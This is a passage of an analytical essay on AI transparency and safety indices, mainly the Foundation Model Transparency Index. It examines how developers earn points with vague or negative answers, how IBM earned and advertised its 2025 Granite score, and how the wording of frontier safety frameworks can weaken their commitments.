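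The case for scoring the Statement is weaker. The institute argues that an endorsement, especially from a company's leaders, publicly commits them to restraint. This argument has some merit, because no leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind has signed, although a few of their employees have, so companies evidently don't all see signing as an easy way to gain a point. But the Statement is one of the institute's own projects, so the indicator rewards companies for supporting the grader's campaign. A company could test carefully, publish everything and still believe that a ban is bad policy.

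Outsiders may learn little about a company's practice from a signature. Z.ai's chief executive signed the Statement, for example, but the reviewers gave the company an F for existential safety.

These two indicators probably don't change grades much. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, full marks instead of none on one of them would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score. That would have lifted xAI, which skipped the survey this time, out of a failing grade. But reviewers choose their own weights, and they seem to have given both indicators little weight. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the Statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither, and both companies got a D for Information Sharing.

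The institute could avoid the objections by listing who replied and who signed without grading either, and by grading only what the answers reveal.

### Limiting these choices

Scoring companies from public evidence whether or not they cooperate removes most of the benefit of refusing. The FMTI did this for every company in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute graded the four companies that ignored its survey in 2026. A publisher should fix the list of companies before sending any invitations, using a criterion the companies can't easily influence, such as how many people use their models. Scoring from public evidence takes a lot of staff time, though AI agents can now do part of the searching.

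This doesn't solve the problem that company-written reports contain more information. An index could publish two scores for each company, one based only on what was public before the team asked and one that includes new disclosures. The first would allow a fair comparison between Anthropic and Google, while the second would still reward companies for disclosing more.

The best solution to the flagship problem is to assess every major release. Repeating all 100 indicators for each model would be wasteful, because many of them, such as whistleblower protection, concern the company and not the model. A short list would be enough, including whether the developer tested the model for serious risks and published the results on time. The index could then show the lowest result next to the flagship's. Publishers would need a threshold based on use or capability, to avoid penalising companies for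 small research models that pose little risk. A widely used model should be assessed even if the company calls it experimental.

An index should also record how many days after a release each document appeared, and mark any fact that a company disclosed for its previous flagship model but not for the current one. It should show the old answer beside the mark so that customers and journalists can ask about the change, but it shouldn't deduct extra points. If it did, a company that disclosed its training compute once and then stopped would score lower than a rival that had never disclosed it, and companies would learn not to disclose anything they might later want to keep secret.

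## Earning points without giving useful information

A company that takes part in an index decides how much each answer reveals, and the FMTI's first two editions scored those answers generously. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that scorers usually rounded half-points up and gave companies the benefit of the doubt in grey areas. Scorers also awarded points to developers that "explicitly disclose that they do not share information about a particular indicator". The 2025 edition is stricter, but it still awards some points for answers that contain very little information.

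### Vague answers

The old indicator on capabilities, which a developer could satisfy with "text generation", was lenient, and so was the one that required developers to explain what each stage of training was meant to change in the model. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the transparency report for IBM's Granite model, describes the objectives as "fairly clear": to create a model for generative AI tasks that is "ready for enterprise use". IBM got the point for this answer, even though it gives a sales goal and doesn't describe any particular stage of training.

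A third indicator covered what else the developer needed to build the model, besides data, computing power and code. A developer could earn the point only by describing these dependencies or making clear that there were none. According to the IBM entry, the company's technical report discusses no dependencies, but "it is not stated explicitly that no additional dependencies are required". The scorers awarded the point anyway and repeated this as their justification.

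An answer can also look precise and still be useless. For computing power, the same report gives "120+120 TFLOPs", and the scorers recorded a total of 240. One TFLOP is a trillion operations. Elsewhere in the report, IBM says it used 256 chips for 2,208 hours, so a total of 240 trillion would mean that each chip managed about 118,000 operations a second, a speed that home computers passed decades ago. The figure only makes sense as a speed, presumably 120 trillion operations per second for each chip in each of two training runs. The total would then be:

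256 chips × 2,208 hours × 3,600 seconds × (1.2 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.4 × 10²³ operations

This is about a billion times the recorded total and close to the 2.0 × 10²³ that the usual rule of thumb gives for a model with 13 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens of training data. The error was almost certainly an honest mistake, because IBM had no reason to hide the correct figure. But it shows that an answer could earn the point just by including a number and a unit. In 2025, developers were also asked how they had measured the figure.

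Scorers did reject some vague answers. In the 2024 edition, AI21 Labs got no point for its answer to a question about who had created the training data. It replied that most people on the internet are wealthy, younger and male, and come from industrialised countries, which any company that trains on web pages could say.

Some vague answers still passed in 2025. Wan and colleagues count Google among the seven developers that disclosed the stages of their model's release. The answer they quote describes an approach that "may start with testing internally, then releasing to trusted testers externally". It doesn't say which of these steps Google took with its flagship model, Gemini 2.5, or how long each lasted. IBM's 2025 report, which Stanford CRFM published, says that IBM pays three suppliers of licensed data "with a license fee", so readers learn only that the data weren't free.

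A short answer is informative if a rival with different practices couldn't truthfully give it. In 2025, nine companies earned a point for disclosing which agent protocols their models support. These are technical standards that let a model work with other software. Some of the companies only named the protocols, but a programmer who wants to connect a tool to the model needs little more than the name.

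### Negative answers

In 2025, IBM earned two points for saying that it doesn't train Granite on prompts from customers of watsonx, its AI platform. One point covered the sources of such data, and the other covered how IBM tells users about it. IBM earned three more for saying that it acquired no new data made by people. These covered the sources of the data, the instructions to workers, and the workers' pay and conditions. Two of those three answers read "Not applicable -- refer to question 9 above", including the answer to question 9. The two statements earned IBM five points in all, compared with total scores of 14 each for Midjourney and xAI.

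Yes-or-no scoring causes this problem. In 2024, several companies asked the FMTI team to mark some indicators as "not applicable", but the team could only give a one or a zero. Giving a zero would penalize a company for not doing something it may be better not to do, while giving a one means a short denial earns the same credit as a full account of how a company pays its workers.

IBM's answer about customer prompts is informative. It quotes the terms of service, which say that "IBM does not use your work to improve IBM models". A business that handles confidential documents can base a decision on that sentence, and can complain if IBM breaks its word. OpenAI gave another useful negative answer in 2024. It said it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, which implied that it could not detect text from GPT-4. A school about to accuse a pupil of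 cheating would want to know this. The answer was OpenAI's only new disclosure that year, and the company's score rose by one point.

Negative answers that embarrass a company are also usually informative, because few companies would give them if they weren't true. In 2024, for example, a developer could earn points by reporting that it didn't filter harmful material from its data, or that it gave its data workers no protections.

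A negative answer is much less useful when the interesting facts lie just outside the question. IBM's statement about human-made data covers only data that it acquired specially for the model. IBM also licenses data from Scale, which the rubric mentions as a possible source of new human-made data. The two are consistent, because IBM may have licensed data that Scale already had. But people may have made those data too, and because IBM classed them as licensed, the questions about instructions, pay and conditions didn't apply to them. IBM went from earning no points in 2024 for disclosing its data workers' instructions, wages, location or protections to earning every point on the subject in 2025, but outsiders still know nothing about anyone's pay.

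Negative answers can also make the industry average overstate gains in openness. Companies earned 17% of the points on data labour in 2023 and 50% in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues attribute much of the rise to three developers that said they used no data labour from outside their own organisations. The other 11 averaged 36%, so the three must have received nearly full marks. Of the developers that disclosed using outside workers, only Stability AI said what it paid them.

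AI21 Labs' results for 2025 suggest a similar effect. The company earned 11 of the 12 points on how it acquired its data, but none of the five on what the data contain. Two of the 12 concern licensed data, and Wan and colleagues report that only IBM disclosed its sources of licensed data, so AI21 Labs must have earned at least one of those two points another way. It probably said that it had no licensed data or that a contract prevented it from answering. AI21 Labs scored nothing on questions about the size of the data or the mix of languages, which can't be answered that way.

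### Referring readers to someone else

A developer that rents its computers may not know how much electricity they used. Since 2025, it can earn the point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the company that has it. This answer is useful if it gives a journalist or regulator someone to ask and the developer couldn't have found out for itself. It isn't useful if the developer never asked, or if the company it names won't answer either.

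The scores on usage data show how much this rule may help a company. According to Wan and colleagues, no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, yet Writer earned all five points. Writer and IBM both said they lacked key information because other businesses run their models, so Writer probably earned some of its points by explaining what it didn't know. Anthropic earned three points, although it has published an analysis of one million conversations with its chatbot.

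The rule on data workers is weaker still. A company can satisfy it by disclosing "that it is not aware of data laborer practices". The first time a company says this, outsiders learn that it hasn't checked how its suppliers treat people. After that, the rule gives it a reason not to check. If it checked and found that workers earned very little, it would have to publish the wage to keep the point it already had for not knowing.

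A contract can have the same effect. IBM at least named its supplier, Webhose, and explained that a confidential contract was why the figure was missing. But IBM agreed to that contract, and a rule that gives full marks for such a clause gives companies no reason to negotiate a more open one. In 2024, the German developer Aleph Alpha explained that it couldn't give outsiders access to its training data because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use. Anyone can read that law, and the company couldn't have negotiated an exemption. Aleph Alpha got no points for data access, while IBM got points in 2025 for citing a private agreement, although on a different indicator.

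Some evidence suggests that companies don't exploit these rules as much as they could. OpenAI earned none of the nine points on computing power in 2025. If it lacked figures on energy, carbon and water, it could have said so, named its provider of computing power as it had in 2024, and asked for three or four points.

### The EleutherAI critique

In October 2023, soon after the first edition came out, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that releases open AI models, published a critique of the index by Nathan Lambert and three co-authors. All four acknowledged a stake, since each had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model that the index had scored, or belonged to an institution involved in the model.

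The critics' main example was GPT-4, which scored 48 even though OpenAI had released neither the weights nor the training data and had said almost nothing about how it built the model. Llama 2 and BLOOM-Z, whose weights anyone could download, scored only slightly more, with 54 and 53, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stanford’s AI transparency index shows foundational models are shrouded in secrecy*. GPT-4 even earned half the points for training methods and basic facts about the model. The critics thought a researcher would give GPT-4 zero and a regulator would give it far less than 48.

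By their count, only three of the 100 points were for the two things that mattered most, with one point for releasing the weights and two for access to the data. Many of the others were for written policies and descriptions of possible harms. They argued that a gun company doesn't become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. They called the index a "mostly pay-to-win game", because a company could hire people to write something about every item on the list without discussing any of them seriously. The article *A new Stanford index to assess the transparency of leading AI models*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also said it was easy to imagine companies gaming the scores, since a company would lose only one point for a serious gap such as keeping its training data secret.

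In a reply that EleutherAI quotes, the FMTI team pointed out that releasing weights helps a developer with six indicators, including those for a change log and for a policy on retiring old versions. The critics answered that GPT-4 had earned five of the six without releasing its weights. They were right that those five did little to reward openness, since closed models could satisfy them too. The exchange also corrected an error in the first version of the critique. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023) had claimed that the index failed to distinguish between models with and without available weights, but the later version acknowledges that one indicator did.

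When a reader made the same complaint about GPT-4, the index team replied that it wanted a broader view of transparency that included a model's effects after release. This is reasonable, because a hospital choosing a chatbot may care more about how long the company keeps patients' data than about downloading the weights. But it means that a company can score 48 overall while scoring zero on everything a researcher needs.

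The two sides also disagreed about whether developers should have to say what they don't do to earn points. BLOOM-Z lost seven points on questions about users' data, although people could download the model and run it without sending its makers anything. The team said it would award such points to a developer that disclosed it did not store or sell users' data. The critics thought it unfair to expect researchers to deny everything they might be accused of. They had a good case for BLOOM-Z, but when a company running a commercial service doesn't mention users' data, it could be keeping none or all of it, so an explicit denial is useful.

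### What the 2025 rules fixed

The 2025 edition dealt with some of these objections, but it created a new problem in the process.

| Objection | Rule in 2025 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can earn points with documents that say little | Developers must list the capabilities they specifically optimised for in later training | Some other indicators still accept vague answers |
| The index undervalues open test procedures | Developers must publish the code and prompts for a test before it counts as reproducible | A company can still choose which tests to publish |
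| Weights and data access carry only three points | One point each for open weights, outside access to data, replicable data and training code | Four points out of 100 |
| Companies that rent computers can't answer questions about energy | A company can name the party that has the information | A company has little reason to ask for it |
| Questions that don't apply cost points | An explicit negative answer can earn the point | One denial can earn several points |
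| Nobody can see how much negotiation changed the scores | The team publishes the average and the largest gain | No breakdown of the reasons |

The new rule on capabilities excludes more answers. Only seven of the 13 companies listed what they had optimised for. The others mostly described what their models were good at, which would have been enough under the old rule. Companies earned 89% of the points on capabilities in 2024 and 40% in 2025. Part of the fall comes from a new indicator, on whether test questions also appear in the training data, for which no company got the point. Without that indicator, the 2025 figure is 54%. The set of companies also changed, but such a large fall is probably due in large part to the stricter wording.

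Requiring code and prompts is the best of the changes, because a company can't meet the requirement with better writing alone, and an outsider can run the code to see whether it gives the published result. Of the twelve companies that published capability tests in 2025, only AI21 Labs and IBM released enough for others to repeat them. Only IBM did so for risk tests.

The objection about weights still stands. OpenAI earned at most three of the 34 points on data, labour and computing power in 2025, so at least 32 of its 35 points came from other parts of the scorecard. Yet it finished ahead of DeepSeek and Meta, which both released their models' weights. The point for outside access to data is also easier to earn than it sounds. IBM got it because Schellman, an auditing firm, had access to the data for a certification. That access has some value, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to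 search the data for copyrighted books.

"Pay-to-win" is only partly right. Wan and colleagues write that scores are "considerably mediated by the effort companies put in", but the richest companies didn't do best. Two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, came second and third, well ahead of Google, Amazon and Meta. Wan and colleagues report an average of 46.4 for established firms and 35.6 for start-ups, but the 46.4 leaves out xAI, which they class as an established firm. With xAI included, the published totals give averages of 41 for established firms and 40 for start-ups. To score well, a company evidently needs staff who are willing to spend weeks on the answers, but it doesn't need to be very large.

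### Lobbying or disclosure?

Developers have commonly contested their scores since the index began. In 2023, all ten developers responded to their draft scores and eight contested them, according to *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*. During the 2025 response phase, scores rose by 9.7 points on average and by 19 for AI21 Labs. A critic could attribute these gains to lobbying.

A company that publishes a new fact is disclosing information, and one that points out a document the scorers missed is correcting a mistake. If a company persuades the scorers to accept an answer they had first rejected, and readers learn nothing new, that counts as lobbying, although the company may be right about what the rule means.

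The scorers don't seem to have given in easily, since companies gained on average only about one point for every two answers they changed or clarified. The 2024 edition gives some reason to think that much of the gain came from disclosure. Companies released new information that year on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to the average score. This figure covers the whole process, not just the response phase, but it shows that new facts alone can raise scores by more than 9.7 points. Missed documents probably also explain part of the gain in 2025, especially for the six companies whose reports the FMTI team had to write itself.

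With little extra work, the index team could show how much of each company's score gain came from disclosure. It could publish each draft answer next to the final one and label the reason for any change in score. The 2024 reports marked whether each answer was a new disclosure. The entries in IBM's 2025 report don't have that label, and the team should bring it back.

### What the index brought into the open

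Some of the new information was valuable. In 2024, Writer disclosed for the first time that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days. It also reported 910,000 chip-hours, 8.2 × 10²³ operations, 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emissions equivalent to 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Readers can compare these numbers with another model's and check them against one another, which they couldn't do with an answer such as "we train our models efficiently". Running 1,024 chips for 74 days makes about 1.8 million chip-hours, twice what Writer reported, so at least one figure is wrong or needs explaining, and a customer can ask Writer which.

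Aleph Alpha disclosed that it employed all its data workers itself, in Germany and under German labour law. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, the model the index scored. The new disclosures covered about two more indicators per company than they earned points for, so companies also released some information that didn't raise their scores.

The best example from 2025 is how companies protect their models' weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Most of the American companies had promised the Biden administration that they would take certain measures to secure the weights. Earlier research cited by Wan and colleagues found that, at the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had signed the commitments had published nothing to show that they were keeping this promise. In the 2025 index, 8 of the 13 companies disclosed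 their measures. The two groups differ, so the numbers don't measure the improvement exactly, but Wan and colleagues say that the index prompted some of the disclosures.

They also argue that a company can earn this point with little or no loss of security. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it probably means a fairly general answer is enough to earn it. A customer may learn that a developer restricts access to its weights, but not whether 20 employees or 2,000 can copy them. Even so, a company that has publicly described its safeguards will find it harder to explain a theft that those safeguards should have prevented.

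The index has led companies to disclose facts they would probably have kept private, but it has also given points for a fair number of statements that contain no useful information. The evidence that it has done some good is stronger than the evidence that companies have deliberately exploited its rules.

### Rewriting a weak indicator

The 2025 indicator on payment for licensed data has several of the faults described above. It could be rewritten like this:

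| | 2025 version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | For each of the five largest sources of licensed data, does the developer disclose details of compensation? | For each of these sources, how does the developer pay, roughly how much, and do the people who created the material get a share? |
| What earns the point | A description of the payment structure in the contract | An answer to all three parts for every source, with the yearly amount given as a range: under $100,000, up to $1 million, up to $10 million, or more |
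| If a contract forbids an answer | The developer says so and gets the point | The developer gets the point only if it gives one combined range for all its suppliers and says when it signed the contract |
| If there are no licensed data | The rule doesn't say | The scorers mark the indicator "not applicable" and leave it out of the total |

The new question has three parts because "details" can mean almost anything. "We pay a licence fee" would now fail, while "we pay a fixed yearly fee of $1 million to $10 million, and the publisher passes none of it on to its authors" would pass. Authors could use that answer when they next negotiate with the publisher.

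Reporting ranges instead of exact figures protects legitimate secrets. A rival that knew exactly what a developer paid for licensed data could use that price to bargain with the same supplier, but it would learn much less from a range whose top is ten times its bottom. Outsiders could still tell whether the developer spends thousands or millions.

The combined range is for developers with confidential contracts. A contract with one supplier may forbid a developer to reveal that supplier's price, but it will often allow a total for all suppliers. A developer with only one supplier couldn't use this option and would lose the point, which is a little unfair if it signed the contract years ago. Readers could tell from the date whether it was an old contract, and whether companies were still signing such clauses after the rule changed.

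Marking the indicator "not applicable" stops a denial from earning as much as an answer. The denial should cover every stage of training and any data that contractors licensed for the developer, so that a company can't avoid disclosure by having someone else buy the data. If the FMTI marked every indicator that a company answers with a denial "not applicable", IBM would lose the five points it got for customer prompts and human-made data, but its score would be 90 out of 95, or 94.7%, almost the same as its current 95%. A company with 20 points out of 100, five of them from denials, would fall to 15 out of 95, or about 16%.

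A developer could still lie about the range, and catching that would take an audit. But IBM's current answer would no longer earn the point. IBM would have to give ranges for OntoChem, IEEE and Scale and say whether any of the money reaches the people who made the data. For Webhose, it would have to get the supplier's permission or give a combined figure for all four.

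## IBM Granite: a record score and its use in marketing

IBM scored a record 95 on the 2025 FMTI, up from 64 in 2024 and 23 points ahead of second-placed Writer. It advertised the result in an announcement, on its research blog and on the product pages for Granite, its family of language models. IBM's answers are public, so anyone can check whether it earned the score honestly and whether the advertising matches what the index measured.

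### From 64 to 95

IBM's 31-point rise doesn't measure how much more open the company became, because most of the indicators had changed. But the new indicators weren't easier. Of the nine companies scored in both years, only IBM and Writer gained points and the other seven lost points, according to the results page of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

IBM earned all 34 points on data, labour and computing power, 28 of the 30 on the model, and 33 of the 36 on distribution and use. No company earned either of the two points IBM missed on the model. The three it missed on distribution and use were for disclosing usage by country, the names of its largest business customers, and figures on how often it enforces its usage policy.

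IBM also earned six points that no other company did. Wan and colleagues name three of them: the sources of its licensed data, code for training the model, and risk tests that outsiders can repeat. The published percentages show that the other three must be among the four indicators that cover the languages and subjects in the training data, outside access to the data, and whether outsiders could rebuild it. Besides IBM, only Writer earned any of these four points, and it earned one.

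### Answers written for the scorers

The main reason to suspect gaming is that IBM clearly wrote its answers with the scorers in mind. In the report that Stanford CRFM published, many of IBM's answers, including the one about Webhose, closely follow the FMTI team's samples. IBM's lists of capabilities, benchmarks and risks all open with the same words as the samples. The sample answer on water begins "Our model yielded an estimate of 20 ML water" (ML stands for megalitres, or millions of litres), and IBM kept the awkward grammar but changed the number to 2.1.

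But IBM copied only the wording. The sample calculates water use by multiplying energy use by a national average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. IBM instead used 2.83, which it had measured at its own data centre. With the average, it could have reported about 1.4 million litres instead of 2.1 million and still earned the point, as a company that only wanted to look good would have done.

Some other answers are much weaker. IBM earned three points by stating three times, in the same words, that it has no data on how outsiders use Granite, even on its own platform, watsonx.ai. But the same report lists watsonx.ai as a top channel "by tokens consumed" and says that most of the platform's usage is in the US. IBM evidently has some usage figures, perhaps from billing. The FMTI defines usage data broadly enough to include them, so the three points look generous.

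The scorers were also generous about safeguards. To earn the point for showing how well its safeguards work, a developer has to publish risk results from before and after applying them, or report that it doesn't reduce risk in this way. IBM trains Granite to be safer, but it said it hadn't measured the risks beforehand because the earlier version of the model wasn't suitable for such tests. The scorers accepted this explanation. Wan and colleagues list IBM among three companies that disclose evaluations of how well their safeguards work, although IBM had told them it had no before-and-after comparison.

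On a strict count, 15 of IBM's 95 points came from answers that amount to a denial, a lack of information or a refusal. Some of these are useful, such as the promise not to train on customers' prompts. Without all 15, IBM would still have 80 points, more than Writer's 72. Most of IBM's score therefore reflects information outsiders can use rather than gaming.

### What outsiders can do with IBM's answers

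IBM names IEEE, an engineering association that publishes journals, as one of the suppliers of its licensed data. An engineer who has published with IEEE can now ask it whether IBM's licence covers their articles, while authors whose work other developers have licensed don't know whom to ask.

IBM also discloses the mix of languages in its data, excluding computer code. English makes up 80% of the documents and Korean 0.20%. A bank that wants a chatbot for Korean customers would know to test Granite carefully in Korean before buying. The percentages describe the documents before IBM decided how much of each source to use, so the final mix may differ.

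For the public datasets, IBM refers readers to nine pages of its technical paper on Granite 3.0, which link to each dataset. A newspaper can search those datasets for its own articles, but not the private datasets that IBM put together itself.

A university lab can use IBM's training code to build a model with a similar design, but it can't confirm that IBM trained Granite with exactly this code. The rubric allows a company to release code that differs from what it uses internally.

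IBM reports that it trained Granite 3.0 8B over 120 days on 768 chips, using 832,102 chip-hours in total. But 768 chips running continuously would reach that total in 45 days. Long interruptions could explain the gap, or IBM may have used some of the chips for other work. A customer can ask IBM for the reason, but the scorers gave IBM the points for these answers without mentioning the discrepancy.

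IBM puts the cost of Granite 3 8B at $10 million: $4 million to process data, $2 million to find the best training settings, $2 million for the final run, and $2 million for later stages of training. It calculated these amounts from chip-hours at a market price of $2.25 each. A start-up could use them to budget the computing power for a similar model, but they aren't the full cost. The sample answer also includes staff and data purchases, which IBM doesn't mention.

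IBM tested Granite 3.0 for risks with AttaQ, its own public set of hostile questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, the model scored between 0.81 (for leaking personal information) and 0.87 (for deception). IBM holds back any model that averages less than 0.8 across AttaQ's seven categories. Anyone can download the model and the questions to repeat the test.

Outsiders can also see a flaw in IBM's threshold. A model that scored 0.9 in six categories and 0.2 in the seventh would average exactly 0.8, so IBM could release it despite a serious weakness. Another answer in the report gives an AttaQ result of 8.15, which is impossible on this scale and is presumably a typo. The scorers gave IBM the point for that answer too. Because the detailed results are for Granite 3.0, a customer using Granite 3.3 would have to run the test again.

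In its most candid answer, IBM discloses that it gave Salesforce and LMSYS Chatbot Arena early access to its models, and that it can look at the results before deciding whether they appear on the leaderboard (a public ranking of models). Customers therefore know that a good early ranking for Granite may be one that IBM chose to show. A company that cared only about its image would have worded this answer more vaguely.

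### How IBM advertised the score

IBM used the index in its marketing even before ranking first. Gauthier and Leist, two IBM employees, wrote in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that Granite had earned a "top five rank". This must refer to the 2024 edition, in which IBM missed more than a third of the points and finished 21 points behind the leader. They didn't mention the score. They argued that the rank, together with a certificate for how IBM manages its AI work, should give businesses more confidence in using Granite for their "most critical workloads". Neither the rank nor the certificate shows how often Granite makes mistakes.

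The announcement of the 2025 result was more careful. IBM (2025) gave the score, named Granite 3.3 as the model assessed, and added that it had since released Granite 4.0. But it also claimed that this level of transparency lets businesses use AI with "greater reliability, accuracy and control". Transparency helps a customer find out how reliable a model is, but doesn't make the model more reliable. In its FMTI report, for example, IBM says Granite scored about 90% on HumanEval, a programming test, and 8% on problems from a difficult school mathematics competition. A customer who reads this should trust Granite's code much more than its mathematics.

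A later IBM Research blog post moved from transparency to responsibility in its headline, *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. The post puts the 95% score alongside claims that IBM vetted each piece of training data, avoided copyrighted content and built models that can withstand attacks. The FMTI team didn't check any of these claims, but a reader could easily think the score supports them.

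IBM's own FMTI report casts doubt on the claim about copyright. According to the report, IBM trained Granite partly on text from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and most web pages are under copyright. IBM may have meant only that it avoided pirated books and similar material, which would be easier to believe.

The same post describes work with two companies, DataForce and Defined.ai, to collect data from people, yet IBM stated in its FMTI report that it had acquired no new human-made data. Customers have good reason to ask IBM about this apparent conflict, though both statements could be true. IBM used some of Defined.ai's data to train add-ons for Granite, and it doesn't say which version of Granite, if any, it trained on DataForce's data.

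IBM also applied the score to models that nobody had assessed. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* introduced machine-readable records for Granite 4.0 and said that the models "hold the number one spot" on the index. IBM's FMTI report includes a few facts about Granite 4, such as its size and the number of chips used to train it, but the figures for computing power, energy, cost and risk are all for Granite 3.

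The machine-readable records are an improvement, because customers can use software to compare them. Granite 4.0 might well have come first if the FMTI team had scored it. But a company's openness about one model is a poor predictor of its openness about the next. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing its training compute.

The vaguest claim is on IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* page, where IBM writes that it has "achieved the top ranking" on the index without giving the year, the score or the model. The page already includes instructions for Granite 5.0, so a buyer could think the ranking covers the new models. Further down, IBM claims that Granite beats similar models on safety benchmarks. The page links to the report, but a buyer has to open it to learn that the ranking doesn't measure safety. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a news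 article in Brazil's Exame, explains in a single sentence that the score measures what a company discloses and not how good its model is.

The ranking is genuine, and IBM never states outright that the index measures safety or lawful data. The clearest error is the claim about Granite 4.0. The rest is misleading mainly because of what IBM puts next to the score and what it leaves out. There is no evidence on whether this has led any customer to misunderstand the score.

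### Why IBM can afford to be so open

IBM gives up less by disclosing information about its models than OpenAI or Google would. It already gives Granite's weights away and makes money from the products around them. For example, customers who use Granite through watsonx.ai get legal protection against copyright claims, while those who download it for free don't. Being open about the model helps IBM sell the paid service.

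Granite models are also small. The largest Granite 4.2 model has only 30 billion parameters, according to *IBM lance Granite 4.2, les tout derniers grands modèles de langage*, a French news article. A rival building one of the most capable models would learn little from how IBM spent $10 million on computing power. Wan and colleagues point out that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power.

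The legal risks differ too. Anthropic, for example, settled one copyright lawsuit, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. IBM Research suggests that some companies took shortcuts with their data and don't want to draw attention to them. This is plausible, but IBM competes with these companies and has an interest in saying so.

The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many points on data, labour and computing power as the other nine. IBM's perfect score accounts for only part of the gap, because the other three still average about 16 points, compared with about 4 for the other nine. But selling to businesses isn't enough to make a company open. Amazon earned only 3 of the 26 points for acquiring data, describing data and computing power.

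It isn't clear that openness is profitable, even for IBM. An IBM Research post cites a survey of 915 executives, in which the organisations that invested most in AI ethics reported 30% higher operating profit from AI than those that invested least. But IBM helped to run the survey, and profitable companies may have more to spend on ethics. The post also cites an estimate that closed models, whose developers keep at least the weights secret, account for about 96% of the revenue from running AI models.

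IBM's score of 95 therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI or Google could publish as much with little harm to their businesses. But some of IBM's disclosures would do little harm to any developer. A company reveals no technical secrets by naming the firms that test its models or by saying whether it can stop a leaderboard from publishing a bad result.

### Rules for quoting a score

A company that advertises a score should name the model version that earned it, even after it releases a newer one. It shouldn't have to stop citing the score when the new model comes out. Under that rule, IBM could not have announced its result for Granite 3.3, because it had already released Granite 4.0. But the company should list which answers it has updated for the new model. Answers about the company itself, such as its whistleblower policy, can carry over if they are still true.

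The company should also give the date of the assessment along with the year of the edition. In 2025, companies chose their flagship models as of May and the results came out in December, so the score was for a flagship model from seven months earlier.

The advertisement should state that the score measures disclosure, not safety, quality or whether the training data are lawful. This matters most when the score appears next to claims about the other three. A link to the full report isn't enough, since few buyers will read its 100 answers.

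Finally, a score should expire when the next edition comes out, or a year after publication if there is no new edition by then. A company could still mention an expired score as a past result, but it would have to take part again to have a current one. Without an expiry date, a company with a record score has a good reason to skip the next edition, because its score is much more likely to fall than to rise.

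The FMTI team can't force companies to follow these rules, but it could publish recommended wording with each result. For IBM's trust page, the wording might be: "IBM scored 95 out of 100 for disclosure in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which assessed Granite 3.3 as of May 2025. The index does not measure safety, accuracy or the lawfulness of training data, and this score does not apply to Granite 5.0."

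## Safety policies that score well on paper

Many of IBM's answers describe a model that already exists, so outsiders can check some of them. A safety framework consists mostly of promises about models the company hasn't built yet. Reviewers can compare the framework with a list of what a good policy should contain, and a company can earn a better grade by adding whatever is missing. But nobody can tell from the text whether managers would delay a profitable model to comply with the framework.

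Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They are more concerned that many commitments are too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

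### The wording that empties a promise

The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks under SaferAI's four headings: how a company identifies risks, how it measures them, what it does about them, and who is in charge. Ideally, each promise commits the company to apply a named safeguard if a model's result on a named test crosses a set threshold, and lets a named person stop the release until the safeguard works. The institute's grading sheets show how companies can include each of these features without committing to much.

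| Feature that earns credit | Wording that weakens it | Example from the 2026 sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for danger | A description with no test or number | OpenAI describes what a dangerous model could help someone do, with no clear link to specific tests |
| Evaluation | A promise to test, without saying what result would count | Meta gives test scores that matter for hacking, but none for chemical and biological weapons |
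| Safeguard | A list of measures with no trigger | xAI mentions safety training and filters, but not when it would strengthen them |
| Decision-maker | An unnamed body, or one that executives can overrule | Google DeepMind leaves release decisions to "the appropriate governance function" |

A developer can set numerical risk thresholds without committing to act on them. xAI has numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but it hasn't tied them to particular safeguards. It also writes that the benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A checklist with a point for numerical thresholds would still favour xAI over OpenAI, whose thresholds are mostly qualitative. The institute's panel gave xAI's framework a D and OpenAI's a C+, so expert judgement worked better than a checklist here.

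Experts disagree about how exact a threshold can be. Cumming reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, wants companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of their systems is below one in a hundred million. Anthropic argues that the science of testing can't yet settle much simpler questions. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. If Anthropic is right, any company that published a probability of catastrophe would be guessing. An index's graders could still ask which test result triggers which safeguard, because a company can answer that without knowing the probability.

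Some promises also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to the risks from other companies' models if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and its own safeguards remain stronger than the others'. This is partly reasonable, since a safeguard on one model achieves little if criminals can use a rival model without it. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. If every developer has a similar clause, one careless company can give the others an excuse to weaken their safeguards.

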